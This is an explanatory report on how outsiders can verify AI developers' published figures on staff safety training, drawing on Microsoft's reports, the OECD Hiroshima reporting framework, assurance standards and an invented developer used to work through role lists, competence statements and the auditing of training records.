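# Verifying AI developers' claims about safety training for their staff

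## What AI developers report about staff safety training and who checks it

AI developers train their staff on company policy, the risks of AI products, security and how to review a system before release. Some publish figures about these courses, such as the share of employees who finished one or the number of sessions held. They usually do so under a voluntary framework, a set of commitments or reporting questions that developers can decline to join without legal penalty. Developers offer the figures as a sign that the people who handle powerful AI systems know how to do so safely. Readers outside the company cannot tell from the published text whether a figure is true, or whether it would be evidence of safe handling if it were.

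Staff safety training is sometimes confused with the safety training of AI models. In AI research, "training" normally means adjusting a model's internal parameters using data, and "safety training" is the part of that process in which developers teach the model, for instance, to refuse harmful requests. In staff training, an employee watches a video, attends a workshop or takes a quiz, and a computer system logs it.

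In a typical claim, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of "Trust Code", the company's business conduct course, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. It also reports more than 45 learning sessions on responsible AI since January 2026, with over 4,000 attendees, and new "learning paths" with different material for different roles. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) also gave a figure of 99%.

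### What Microsoft's figures count

The 2026 report holds two more training figures, and it helps to see them all together.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (2024 report) | Employees who completed the responsible AI module of the annual conduct course by 31 December 2023 | The headcount behind the percentage, the length of the module, whether anyone could fail it |
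| 99% (2026 report) | Employees who completed the latest edition of the whole conduct course | The date, and how much of the course concerns responsible AI |
| Over 45 sessions, more than 4,000 attendees | Sessions on responsible AI since January 2026 in a programme on machine learning, AI and data science | Whether a person at five sessions counts once or five times, and what jobs the attendees do |
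| More than 3,000 engineers | Attendance at workshops on threat modelling for AI agents (working out in advance how someone could attack or misuse them) | How many engineers needed the workshop, and whether they now use the method |
| Over 500 resources | AI-related sessions, recordings and reference texts on offer to employees in 2025 | How many people used them, and how many of them concern safety |

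The two 99% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the completion rate held steady between 2023 and 2026. The older figure covers a single module and has a cut-off date, while the newer one covers a whole conduct course with no cut-off date. An employee who finished the course presumably finished whatever it contained on responsible AI, so the newer figure probably implies a similar completion rate for that material.

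Completion rates for this kind of training also vary little. Microsoft described the course in 2024 as mandatory for all employees, and a large employer that makes a course compulsory and sends reminders will get close to 100% completion more or less regardless of what the course teaches. A rate of 99% therefore mostly shows that the company enforces its own rule, which a rate of 70% would call into question.

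An outsider also cannot recompute the 99% figure, because Microsoft published it without the number of employees or the number of completions. By contrast, on the same page of the 2024 report, Microsoft wrote that its responsible AI community grew from 350 members to over 400 in half a year, an increase of 16.6%. Adding 16.6% to 350 gives about 408, which fits "over 400". This very weak test does not prove that the community has 408 members, but it would have exposed a slip.

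A company-wide completion rate of 99% does not show whether the engineers who configure the test environments for the company's most capable models took the course, or whether it taught them anything about that work. If the company employs 200,000 people, the missing 1% is 2,000 people. That could include all of these engineers if there are 300 of them, though this is unlikely. More likely, they finished the course but learned nothing from it about configuring test environments, because a conduct course for the whole company also has to suit the sales force.

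The session figures relate more closely to technical staff, but they are harder to interpret. If Microsoft counts attendances, 4,000 could mean anything from about 90 people who went to all 45 sessions to 4,000 people who each went once. The threat-modelling workshops are probably the most relevant item in the table, because they teach a specific task to the people who perform it. The role-based learning paths could be more relevant still, but Microsoft gives no enrolment or completion figure for them.

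"Responsible AI" also covers more than safety. Microsoft's 2024 report lists six values under the term: transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. A course on responsible AI could reasonably spend most of its time on fairness and privacy. In that case, a reader looking for evidence about accidents with frontier models (the most capable models of their day) would learn very little from the course's completion rate.

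### Training inputs and competence

Everything in the table is a training input, meaning something a company delivered or its staff attended, such as hours, sessions, enrolments or completions. The 99% is a completion rate, which is the share of a stated group of staff whose records show that they finished a stated course in a stated period. The 2026 figure does not fully meet that definition because Microsoft states no period.

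Competence is the ability to do a stated task to a stated standard under realistic conditions. Completing training is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An engineer may score full marks on a quiz about secure testing and then leave a network connection open in a test environment that should have none, while a colleague who skipped the course may have set up such environments safely for ten years. The difference between training and competence matters most in high-stakes roles, meaning jobs in which one person's error could cause a serious incident or fail to stop one. Researchers have had to study how well completed courses predict performance in these jobs.

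Outcome evidence shows what staff can do or actually do. The closest thing to it in Microsoft's 2026 report is a count of completed reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company conducted more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. These counts measure how much reviewing was done. They would provide some evidence of the reviewers' competence if Microsoft also published how often a review passed a product with a fault that was found later.

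Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. Assurance is an independent reviewer's stated conclusion on a claim, and "reasonable" assurance rests on more evidence than "limited" assurance. Neither implies that staff are competent. An auditor could confirm from Microsoft's records that 99% of employees finished Trust Code, a conduct course, and issue the strongest opinion available, but that opinion would cover only whether they completed the course.

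### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Microsoft's annual report stems from a July 2023 promise, which the company presented as going beyond the voluntary commitments that it and other developers had made to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes those commitments as three duties: making sure products are safe before release, securing AI models and systems, and earning public trust. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and eight more in September. Staff training is not one of the three duties, so a signatory that publishes a training figure is doing more than it committed to.

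The G7 group of large economies has set up a reporting system that covers staff training. At its 2023 summit in Hiroshima, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, for a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the resulting questionnaire opened in February 2025 to developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI systems. The OECD publishes their answers on its website.

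The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* covers staff training in its section on governance and incident management. Question 4b is "Are relevant staff trained on your organization's governance policies and risk management practices?", with a short follow-up on how they are trained.

A company can answer question 4b fully and truthfully without giving any numbers. It decides which staff are "relevant" and what counts as "trained", so a yearly email with a link to the policy might do. The training also only has to cover the organisation's policies and practices, which is narrower than the ability to carry them out. The G7 wanted a questionnaire that a wide range of organisations would agree to fill in, and an open question about practices serves that purpose. Companies therefore choose whether to include a completion rate.

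(Anyone who searches the published answers for the word "training" should take care. Question 3d concerns the data that developers use to train models, and question 7b concerns programmes that teach users and the public about AI. A company with a generous answer to 7b may have a thin one to 4b.)

*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a handbook for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, has the best available summary of companies' answers. In the answers to version 1.0 of the reporting framework, the ministry found yearly compulsory courses on security and privacy, courses that lead to a professional certificate, scenario-based training, hackathons, and purple-team exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together to improve a system's security. The handbook suggests that new participants describe any company-wide, role-specific or individual programmes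 they run, but for this question it does not suggest that they give completion rates or results. That seems a missed opportunity, since a company that runs scenario training or purple-team exercises will usually know how its staff did and could report this as evidence of outcomes.

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's blog post on the first 19 reports, is more general. It notes that participants' governance programmes generally include staff training and procedures for responding to incidents, and in some cases board oversight. This finding describes what organisations reported, and it is so general that it would be surprising if it were false.

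Some of the filings also have odd dates. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a publication date of 15 April 2025, but its reporting period is the second quarter of 2025, which had begun only two weeks earlier. This hardly matters for a description of standing policy, but it would matter a good deal for a training completion rate, because a developer can't know how many people finished a course in a quarter with eleven weeks left.

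By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had filed, according to the ministry. They include Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, nine Japanese companies, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and xAI are not on the list. The OECD's 2025 analysis of the filings, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations according to its abstract, but 25 reports according to the framework's home page. The home page probably gives a later total by mistake, since the ministry's dates show that 20 organisations had filed by June 2025 and 25 by the following May. This error is harmless, but similar errors also get into training figures, which outsiders cannot check against a second source.

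#### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the framework on 28 May 2026. It has the same seven sections, but some questions have changed, and participants now answer with a mix of multiple choice and free text. The new version separates the questions by role, so that model developers, application developers and deployers can each focus on what applies to them, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral, pledged to report under it. The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September 2026.

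Much of this follows requests from the first participants, who wanted drop-down menus, clearer guidance, modules for particular roles and easier reporting. Multiple choice makes companies easier to compare, because every company that ticks a box has made the same statement. But it also provides less detail. A verifier who reads a paragraph about a purple-team exercise can ask who took part, when, and what they found. A tick beside "role-specific training" gives the verifier much less to ask about, unless the company adds detail in the free-text field.

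#### Who checks the answers

The OECD acknowledges that it does not check whether developers' answers to its reporting framework are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, secretariat staff confirm only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that the links work. The organisation itself attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

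A company that reported a 99% completion rate when its own records showed 89% would pass every check the secretariat makes. The OECD estimates that the form takes about three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily the company can gather the information. That is enough time to describe a training programme, but probably not to check a completion rate against personnel records unless somebody has already done that work.

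A stricter system could build on two of the existing rules. The OECD may ask an organisation for supporting information that stays out of the public report, and it may delist an organisation that turns out to have given inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its submission. But the secretariat does not look for inaccuracies, so delisting for them would depend on an employee, a journalist or a court case revealing them. The OECD also tells participants to leave confidential and proprietary data out of their submissions. This is sensible for a public website, but it means the report will never include the evidence for a training figure, which consists of records about named employees.

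Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, have recommended stronger verification of the information in the reports. The published list of changes in version 2.0 does not include stronger verification.

### Where European law comes in

In the European Union, the distinction between voluntary and required training is less clear. Under the European Commission's voluntary AI Pact, companies pledge to act on parts of the EU's AI Act early. One of the core pledges is to promote AI literacy among staff. As with question 4b, a company can keep this pledge in many ways, and no fixed measure shows whether it has.

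Article 4 of the AI Act made something similar compulsory. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. The duty applied from February 2025. Requiring a level of literacy is closer to requiring competence than attendance, but the article specified no training hours, test or completion rate, and "to their best extent" left companies plenty of discretion.

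That wording can no longer be relied on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, to remove the duty from companies and have the Commission and the member states encourage literacy instead. An Omnibus became law in 2026, so anyone treating a training claim as a matter of legal compliance has to start from the amended article. Whether companies have a legal duty matters for verification because a regulator can ask for records under such a duty, while a verifier checking a pledge sees only what the company agrees to show.

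Even a strict literacy duty would do little to establish whether staff in high-stakes roles are qualified. General knowledge of what AI systems can do and how they go wrong is useful for nearly everyone who works with them, but it does not qualify a person to decide whether a frontier model is ready for release.

### How outsiders score developers

Several outside groups grade AI companies. The most detailed recent effort is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts used it to assign letter grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

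None of the 37 indicators has staff training in its name. The indicator on risk governance includes safety-oriented culture, and three indicators cover whistleblowing, including whether employees feel safe raising concerns. Reviewers could give weight to training under one of these indicators, since the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, but they don't have to. Microsoft is not one of the nine companies in the index, so its 99% figure does not affect the results.

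One of the index's indicators tracks whether a company has submitted a report under the Hiroshima framework. This is reasonable to reward if the aim is to encourage disclosure. However, the OECD publishes the company's training claims without checking their substance, and the index then credits the company for the report's existence, so neither outside organisation has tested the claims.

The institute also sends companies a survey of 35 questions to fill gaps in what they publish. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies, and nine concern safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered this year, and the other four companies did not. A survey can bring out facts that a company never thought to publish, so it would be a natural place to ask for training completion rates by role. The answers would still be the company's own account,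 and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue what is hard to measure, such as safety culture.

Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for the eight White House commitments and used it to score 16 companies, based only on what each had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

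A company that scores zero here may do nothing to protect its weights, or it may do a great deal and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. The rubric cannot distinguish between the two because it measures disclosure. This ambiguity also bears directly on training claims. Measuring disclosure is a fair way to assess public accountability, and Wang and colleagues rightly conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments and that those disclosures should be verifiable.

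Suppose either scheme added a line on staff training. Company A publishes a rate of 99%, and its records support that figure. Company B also publishes 99%, but leaves out contractors, people on leave and everyone who joined in the past six months; with them included, the rate is 84%. Company C trains its test engineers thoroughly but publishes nothing. A and B would get the same score, and C would come last. More careful grading would not help, because no grader has seen the records that distinguish A from B, which are the training software's log of who took which course and the list of people who worked for the company at the time.

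Graders can catch some errors from outside, such as when a company gives two different rates for the same year or a former employee says the course never took place. They would miss a wrong figure that the company repeats consistently. To rule that out, the company would have to open its records to an outside auditor or an evaluator who works inside the company. That person could not start from the sentence Microsoft published in 2026, because it does not specify the period, the number of employees, or who counts as an employee.

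## Turning a training figure into a claim that can be checked

Larkfield is an invented developer with 2,000 staff, 60 of whom work in high-stakes roles. It writes in its annual report, "99% of our staff completed safety training, with an average of six hours per person." The completion figure resembles Microsoft's 99%, and the claim may well be true, but a verifier can't do much with it until Larkfield says what it counted.

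### What the two numbers allow

If 99% of Larkfield's 2,000 people completed the training, 20 did not. As with Microsoft's missing 1%, all 20 could be among the 60 people in high-stakes roles, in which case only 40 of those 60 finished, a completion rate of 67%. If none of the 20 are in that group, its completion rate is 100%, and Larkfield would publish the same 99% in both cases.

The worst case is unlikely. If the 20 were a random draw from the whole company, there would be about a 54% chance that all 60 had finished. But people who miss a compulsory course are rarely a random draw. Engineers preparing a launch, for example, have more reason than most to put off training. The true rate among the 60 is probably still well above 67%, but a reader can count on only 67% from the published figure.

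The same arithmetic works for any group. If *m* people in the company did not finish, the completion rate in a group of *k* people is at least 1 − *m*/*k*, or zero if *k* is no larger than *m*. Larkfield's 99% could therefore be true even if nobody on a team of 20 or fewer had finished, and the group that approves releases may well be that small. To guarantee from the company-wide figure alone that 95% of the 60 finished, Larkfield would need a rate of at least 99.85%, or no more than three non-completers in the whole company, so publishing the rate for the 60 would be much easier.

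The mean of six hours is even less informative about the 60 people in high-stakes roles, because they make up 3% of the staff and their hours hardly affect it. It implies 12,000 hours of training in total. If those 60 people each took only a one-hour course, everyone else would need to average about 6 hours and 9 minutes for the mean to be six hours. If they each had 40 hours of specialist training instead, everyone else could average just under 5 hours and the mean would be the same.

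### The parts of the claim

**Who counts as staff.** Suppose Larkfield's 2,000 people were all employees, and it also used 200 contractors who never took the course. The rate across both groups would be 1,980 out of 2,200, or 90%. Leaving contractors out is hard to justify, because a contractor who can change the settings of a test environment can make the same mistake as an employee. A draft training standard from GRI (2025), which writes standards for company sustainability reports, would have each company count employees separately from other workers whose work the company controls.

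New joiners are harder to account for. A grace period of about a month is reasonable for a company-wide course, but an engineer could configure a test environment in the first week. For high-stakes roles, a better rule is that nobody starts the work before finishing the course, so no grace period is needed. Larkfield can reasonably leave out people on long leave if it counts them again when they return. The rate will also be too high if the completions include people who have since left but the headcount does not, and in a company with high turnover it could even pass 100%. The remedy is to take a list of staff on one date and check whether each person on it has finished the course.

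Larkfield has to give the title and version of the course and say what it covers, because a company that runs data centres may also use "safety training" for its course on ladders and electrical equipment. If Larkfield rewrote the course in July, staff who finished in March took a different version.

"Completed" could mean that a person enrolled, opened the last slide, sat through every session or passed a test at the end. GRI's draft separates participation, which includes enrolling and being able to attend, from completion, which requires a person to fulfil all the required components, assessments and learning objectives. Under that definition, someone who failed the quiz has not completed the course. Larkfield should also state the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed, because nearly anyone can pass a multiple-choice quiz with unlimited attempts.

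Under the same draft, companies count training hours whether or not the person finished the course. If Larkfield counted this way, its six-hour mean would include time spent by some of the 20 who did not finish, so the mean and the completion figure would cover slightly different groups of people.

Without a date, "completed" could include someone who last took the course in 2022. Larkfield needs to give the date of its headcount and the period in which staff completed the course.

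Larkfield's sentence does not include what a person should be able to do after the training, and more careful dates and headcounts will not supply it. To add it, the company first has to decide which jobs it is talking about.

### Drawing up the list of high-stakes roles

Job titles are a poor guide. "Research engineer" might describe both a person who writes test questions and a person who controls which networks a model can reach. It works better to start from tasks. GRI's draft mentions job-task analysis, the study of job functions, what their tasks require and the competencies that go with them, as one way to identify training needs, and the same method can produce the list of roles. Larkfield could go about it like this:

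1. Write down the serious incidents it wants to prevent, such as a model under test reaching an outside network, a release that fails one of the company's own safety thresholds, or a report of dangerous behaviour that nobody reads over a weekend.
2. For each incident, trace the actions that one person could take, or fail to take, without a colleague or an automatic check catching the error in time.
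3. Find out who can actually take those actions, using access permissions, sign-off records and on-call rotas. The organisation chart will miss deputies, contractors and the engineer who moved teams but kept the old permissions.
4. Date the list, and record the reasons for leaving out borderline jobs.

Misconfigured test environments contributed to real security breaches in 2026, so the people who set them up belong on almost any frontier developer's list.

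Larkfield has an incentive to keep the list short, because a shorter list is easier to bring to 100%. A verifier can test for this by comparing the list with the access permissions. If someone can change a test environment's network settings and is not on the list, Larkfield should have to explain why. A very long list is also a problem. If Larkfield added 500 people whose errors a colleague would nearly always catch, the rate for the list would be little more informative about the 60 than the company-wide rate is.

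People will disagree about some cases, such as the engineer who maintains the monitoring software but never runs a test. Whether Larkfield publishes the rule it used probably matters more than how it classifies that engineer.

### One competence statement for each role

Each role on the list then needs a statement of the task, the conditions under which the person does it and the standard they must meet. "Understands the risks of testing frontier models" is too vague, because two assessors could watch the same engineer and disagree about whether it was true. Larkfield might write the three statements below. The time limits and error rates are only illustrations.

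| Role | Conditions | Task | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring an evaluation environment | A written test plan, Larkfield's usual tools, no help from colleagues | Set up an environment from which the model can reach only the systems named in the plan; try to connect to other systems before the test starts; show how to stop the run | No connection outside the plan; the run stops within one minute of the command; the engineer does not start the test if any check fails |
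| Approving a release | A release file with test results, known faults and the company's safety thresholds; a launch date close at hand | Find missed thresholds and missing tests; approve or withhold approval, with written reasons | Withholds approval from every file with a missed threshold or missing test; wrongly holds back no more than one sound file in ten |
| Triaging an incident report | Reports as they really arrive, some incomplete and some wrong | Assign a severity level; preserve the logs; pass the most serious reports to the incident lead | Does all this within 30 minutes; misses none of the most serious reports; wrongly escalates no more than one in five of the others |

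The statements for release approval and triage limit both kinds of error, because an approver who blocked every release would never let a bad model through but would be no use to the company. The environment statement has a standard of zero because one open connection may be all that a model needs. It also includes refusing to start the test, since an engineer may know that a check has failed and run the test anyway to meet a deadline.

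These statements cover only the failures that somebody thought of in advance, so an engineer who met the first statement could still mishandle a fault that nobody had seen before. Larkfield should therefore revise the statements after incidents. But a vaguer statement would not prepare the engineer for an unexpected fault either, and it would give a verifier much less to check.

### What existing standards require

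Larkfield does not have to invent all of this wording, because several standards already deal with staff training or competence.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is voluntary. Microsoft aligns its risk management with the framework's four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation documents who is responsible for managing AI risks, which would give Larkfield a starting point for its list of roles. Under GOVERN 2.2, personnel and partners receive training in AI risk management "to enable them to perform their duties and responsibilities" in line with the organisation's policies. Unlike Larkfield's sentence, this covers people who aren't employees and ties training to the job. However, it includes no measure of whether the training worked. A company that gave everyone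 the same one-hour course could claim in good faith to follow it. The wording may also change, since NIST is updating version 1.0 of the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, comes closer to addressing competence. ISO, the international standards body, describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. According to Advisera's *How to organize ISO 42001 training and awareness*, a vendor's guide, clause 7.2 requires a company to define the competencies particular roles need, evaluate whether employees have them, and acquire any that are missing. The company must also keep evidence of competence, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Clause 7.3 covers awareness, including making sure employees know about the company's AI policy.

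Clause 7.2 is close to what Larkfield needs, but its basis for evaluating competence is weak for high-stakes work. According to Advisera, the company evaluates people on their education, training or experience. An engineer with a computer science degree, a course certificate and three years in the job could therefore satisfy the clause without anyone watching them configure an environment. The evaluation can also be circular, because completing a course can count as evidence that the course produced competence.

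Companies can have an outside auditor certify their management system against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers that system only within a defined scope. *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026) explains that a company setting this scope has to determine its role with respect to the AI systems involved. Larkfield might certify the system that governs its customer-service chatbot and leave out its frontier model tests, so a reader has to check the scope first. Even if the scope includes the tests, the certificate means that auditors were satisfied with how Larkfield defines, evaluates and records competence, not that any of the 60 can do the job. Still, a certified company ought to have a set of required competencies for each role and evidence that staff meet them, and a verifier can ask to see both.

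The standard closest to Larkfield's six-hour figure is disclosure 404-1 from GRI (2016), which covers the average hours of training that employees undertook in the reporting period, by gender and employee category. GRI's suggested formula divides the hours provided to a group by the number of employees in it. The categories are broad, such as senior management or technical staff, so Larkfield's 60 would probably be averaged in with the rest of the technical staff. GRI describes the disclosure as giving insight into the scale of a company's investment in training, which seems fair, but does not present the average as a measure of skill.

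The definition of training in GRI 404 also excludes on-site coaching by supervisors, which may well be how most engineers learn to set up a test environment. If Larkfield replaced a day of coaching with a two-hour webinar, its reported training hours would go up.

GRI's 2025 draft replacement for this standard would improve on it. Companies would break down training hours by subject, so readers could tell safety training from sales training. They would also report the outcomes of training, such as changes in knowledge, skills or behaviour, and should show a credible link between the training and those outcomes. However, the draft gives companies a lot of freedom over evidence, since its list of methods includes satisfaction surveys as well as observing people at work. GRI plans to release its revised labour standards in August 2027, according to its *Schedule of Standards projects*, and the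 text could change before then.

### Whether an auditor could accept the claim

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) contains the assurance profession's own test of whether a claim can be checked. It is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. In the standard, "criteria" are the benchmarks used to measure something. For a training figure, the criteria are the definitions of staff, course, completion and period.

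Before accepting the work, a practitioner has to decide whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If they are not, and the company will not change them, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

Suppose that Larkfield rewrites its claim as follows, with A and B standing for numbers that it will fill in from its records and test results:

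> On 31 December 2025, 2,000 people worked for Larkfield as employees or contractors. Of these, 1,980 had completed version 3 of the company safety course during 2025. On the same date, 60 people held a role on our published list of high-stakes roles. Of these 60, A had completed the course for their role during 2025, and B had met the published competence statement for their role in a scored test that year. "Completed" means attended every session and passed the final assessment within two attempts.

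The practitioner can judge the criteria without knowing A or B.

| Characteristic, as the IAASB defines it | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the information helps its intended users make decisions | Little help to anyone deciding whether to trust the people who run the tests | Gives separate figures for those people, one of them on competence |
| Completeness: it omits no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions | Omits the 60, and perhaps contractors and new joiners | Covers everyone on one date, but omits people who did high-stakes work and left during the year |
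| Reliability: different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results | Two auditors could define "completed" differently and reach different rates | Consistent for completions; for competence, only if the test has clear scoring rules |
| Neutrality: the information is free from bias | Larkfield can pick the definitions that give the highest rate | Larkfield still writes the list and sets the standards, though outsiders can now criticise them |
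| Understandability: the intended users can understand it | Plain words, but readers may take "safety training" to mean more than it does | Longer, and readers need the role list and competence statements beside it |

The original claim fails as it stands. The IAASB also does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, and "completed safety training" is vague unless its terms are defined.

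Larkfield could respond with definitions that are precise but slanted. It might count only employees with a year's service and treat anyone who opened the last slide as having completed the course. These criteria would be reliable, because every auditor would arrive at the same number. But they would be unsuitable if readers took that number to cover the whole workforce, because the standard rules out criteria designed for a particular occasion if the resulting information misleads its intended users. The standard also requires that those users have access to the criteria, so Larkfield could not publish only the percentage and leave the definitions in a private letter to its auditor.

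Suitability depends on who will use the figure and for what. A board committee that only wants to know whether the company enforces its compulsory course could reasonably accept the completion rate, if its terms are properly defined. Practitioners presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a recognised standard-setter that follows a transparent process, as long as they are relevant to what the users need to know. An average calculated under GRI 404-1 would probably suit an investor interested in training budgets, but it would not suit someone who wants to know whether the 60 can keep a model inside its test environment.

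The rewritten claim is better, although its sentence on competence is only as reliable as the test behind it. If Larkfield has no such test yet, the practitioner can give assurance on the completion figures alone, since the IAASB allows assurance on the part of a subject that has suitable criteria. The report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The practitioner may also have to consider whether Larkfield is presenting a favourable part and omitting a worse one. If Larkfield wanted assurance on the 1,980 but not on A, the practitioner should ask why.

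## Auditing the training records

Larkfield's rewritten claim is that 1,980 of its 2,000 people completed version 3 of the company safety course in 2025. To check it, a verifier needs the staff list from payroll and the log of who took which course from the learning management system (the software that delivers the courses). The training team probably calculated its 99% from the log alone. That figure could be wrong even if everyone is honest, because such systems often divide completions by enrolments. If nobody enrolled 150 contractors, they are missing from both numbers and the rate still comes to 99%.

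### Recomputing the rate

The verifier can work in this order:

1. Obtain the staff list for 31 December 2025 from payroll, and a list of contractors from whoever pays their invoices. Compare the total with a source that the training team does not maintain, such as the active accounts in the company's sign-in directory.
2. Obtain every record for the course from the learning system, with its version, dates, scores, number of attempts and edit history. Watch an administrator run the export, since someone could have deleted rows from a spreadsheet that arrives by email.
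3. Match the two by staff number. Names are unreliable, because people change them or share them with a colleague.
4. Count each person on the staff list once if they have a valid completion, and divide by the number of people on the list.
5. Trace from the staff list to the log, and ask for an explanation for everyone who has no completion.
6. Trace from the log to the evidence behind it, such as stored quiz answers, sign-in times or the attendance sheet of a workshop.
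7. Check dates, exemptions and any entries that an administrator made by hand.
8. Look for implausibly short completion times and matching answers.

Suppose the export holds 2,130 completions for 2025. Of these, 90 belong to people who had left by 31 December, 40 are repeats by someone who had already finished, and 20 are for version 2 of the course. That leaves 1,980, and the claim holds. If Larkfield had divided 2,130 by 2,000, it would have reported 106.5%, which is obviously wrong. Errors that produce a believable number are harder to notice. If only 1,900 current staff had finished and the training team had also counted 80 leavers, the total would again be 1,980, but the true rate would be 95%.

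Steps 5 and 6 catch different errors. A verifier who starts from the log will miss anyone who was never enrolled, because that person has no entry. A false completion passes step 5 because the person has a record, so the verifier can find it only by checking the evidence behind that record. The hours in Larkfield's original claim need the same check. Some systems credit everyone with the nominal length of the course, in which case "six hours" is that length and not a measurement of the time anyone spent.

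Administrators sometimes enter completions by hand for good reasons, such as a workshop with a paper sign-in sheet or a move to new software. But manual entry is also the easiest way to raise the completion rate, so the verifier should list every manual entry, with who made it and when. Forty manual completions on 30 December, for example, would need an explanation. The verifier should also compare each completion date with when the system created the entry, which can expose backdating. Each exemption should be checked against the published rule, and an exemption for long leave should match a period of leave in the payroll data.

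Completion times are at best suggestive evidence of whether someone took a course. A person who finishes a six-hour course in 11 minutes has almost certainly not taken it, but one who finishes in six hours may have left it open in another tab. People also commonly hurry through training without breaking any rule. In a large trial of phishing training at a US hospital system, staff spent very little time on the training pages.

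Auditors can learn more from matching answers, especially wrong ones. Suppose two people each miss the same five questions on a multiple-choice quiz, and each question has three wrong options. If the wrong options are equally tempting, the chance that the two picked the same one all five times is (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. That looks like strong evidence of copying if the two sit next to each other. But 2,000 people form almost two million pairs, so a search of the whole company will find many innocent matches. These are even more likely in practice because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. A match is therefore a reason to interview the people involved. The method also fails against anyone who has a correct answer key, because their answers look just like an expert's.

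### How many records to check

Steps 1 to 5 need no sampling, because a computer can compare two lists of 2,000 people in seconds. A sample makes sense for step 6, because a person takes several minutes to trace each completion to its evidence.

If a fraction *p* of the recorded completions is false and the verifier draws *n* of them at random, the chance that none of the *n* is false is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance is 5% or less, a verifier who finds no false completions can be 95% confident that the fraction of false completions is below *p*. The sample therefore needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) completions, rounded up. The table applies this formula to Larkfield's 1,980 recorded completions.

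| Share of false records to rule out | Records to check, with none false | False completions that could remain | Completion rate the sample supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Up to 197 | At least 89% |
| 5% | 59 | Up to 98 | At least 94% |
| 2% | 149 | Up to 39 | At least 97% |
| 1% | 299 | Up to 19 | At least 98% |

A verifier who checks 299 records and finds none false can conclude that Larkfield's records show a 99% completion rate and, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of those records are false. Even this does not quite confirm that the actual completion rate is 99%, because some of the records could still be false.

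Applying the same rule to the headline figure would reject Larkfield's claim about 19 times in 20 even if exactly 99% of staff had completed the course. The verifier would draw 299 people from the staff list and accept the claim only if all of them had completed it. If 1% of staff had not, the verifier should expect to find three of them in the sample, and would find none only about 5% of the time (nearer 4% for a company of 2,000). An accurate claim would usually fail because the rule tests whether the completion rate is better than 99%, which Larkfield never claimed.

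A smaller sample makes it too easy for a developer to pass. If 99% of staff completed the course, there is a 55% chance that 59 people drawn at random will all have completed it. If only 97% did, the chance is still 17%. To tell 99% from 98% by sampling, with a 5% risk of error either way, the verifier would need about 900 of the 2,000 records. The full comparison is quicker, so sampling is not worth doing.

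In addition to the random sample, the verifier should check all the manual entries, where false completions are most likely, and the records of all 60 people in high-stakes roles. The verifier also has to set the size of the random sample before drawing it. If one of the 59 sampled records turns out to be false, the verifier can rule out only a rate of false records above about 8%, and cannot fix this by drawing a few more records until the result looks good. To allow for one false record and still rule out a rate of 5%, the verifier has to plan for a sample of 93 from the start.

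The formula also assumes that the verifier can recognise a false completion by looking at the evidence for it, which is a much bigger assumption than random sampling.

### What existing assurance work covers

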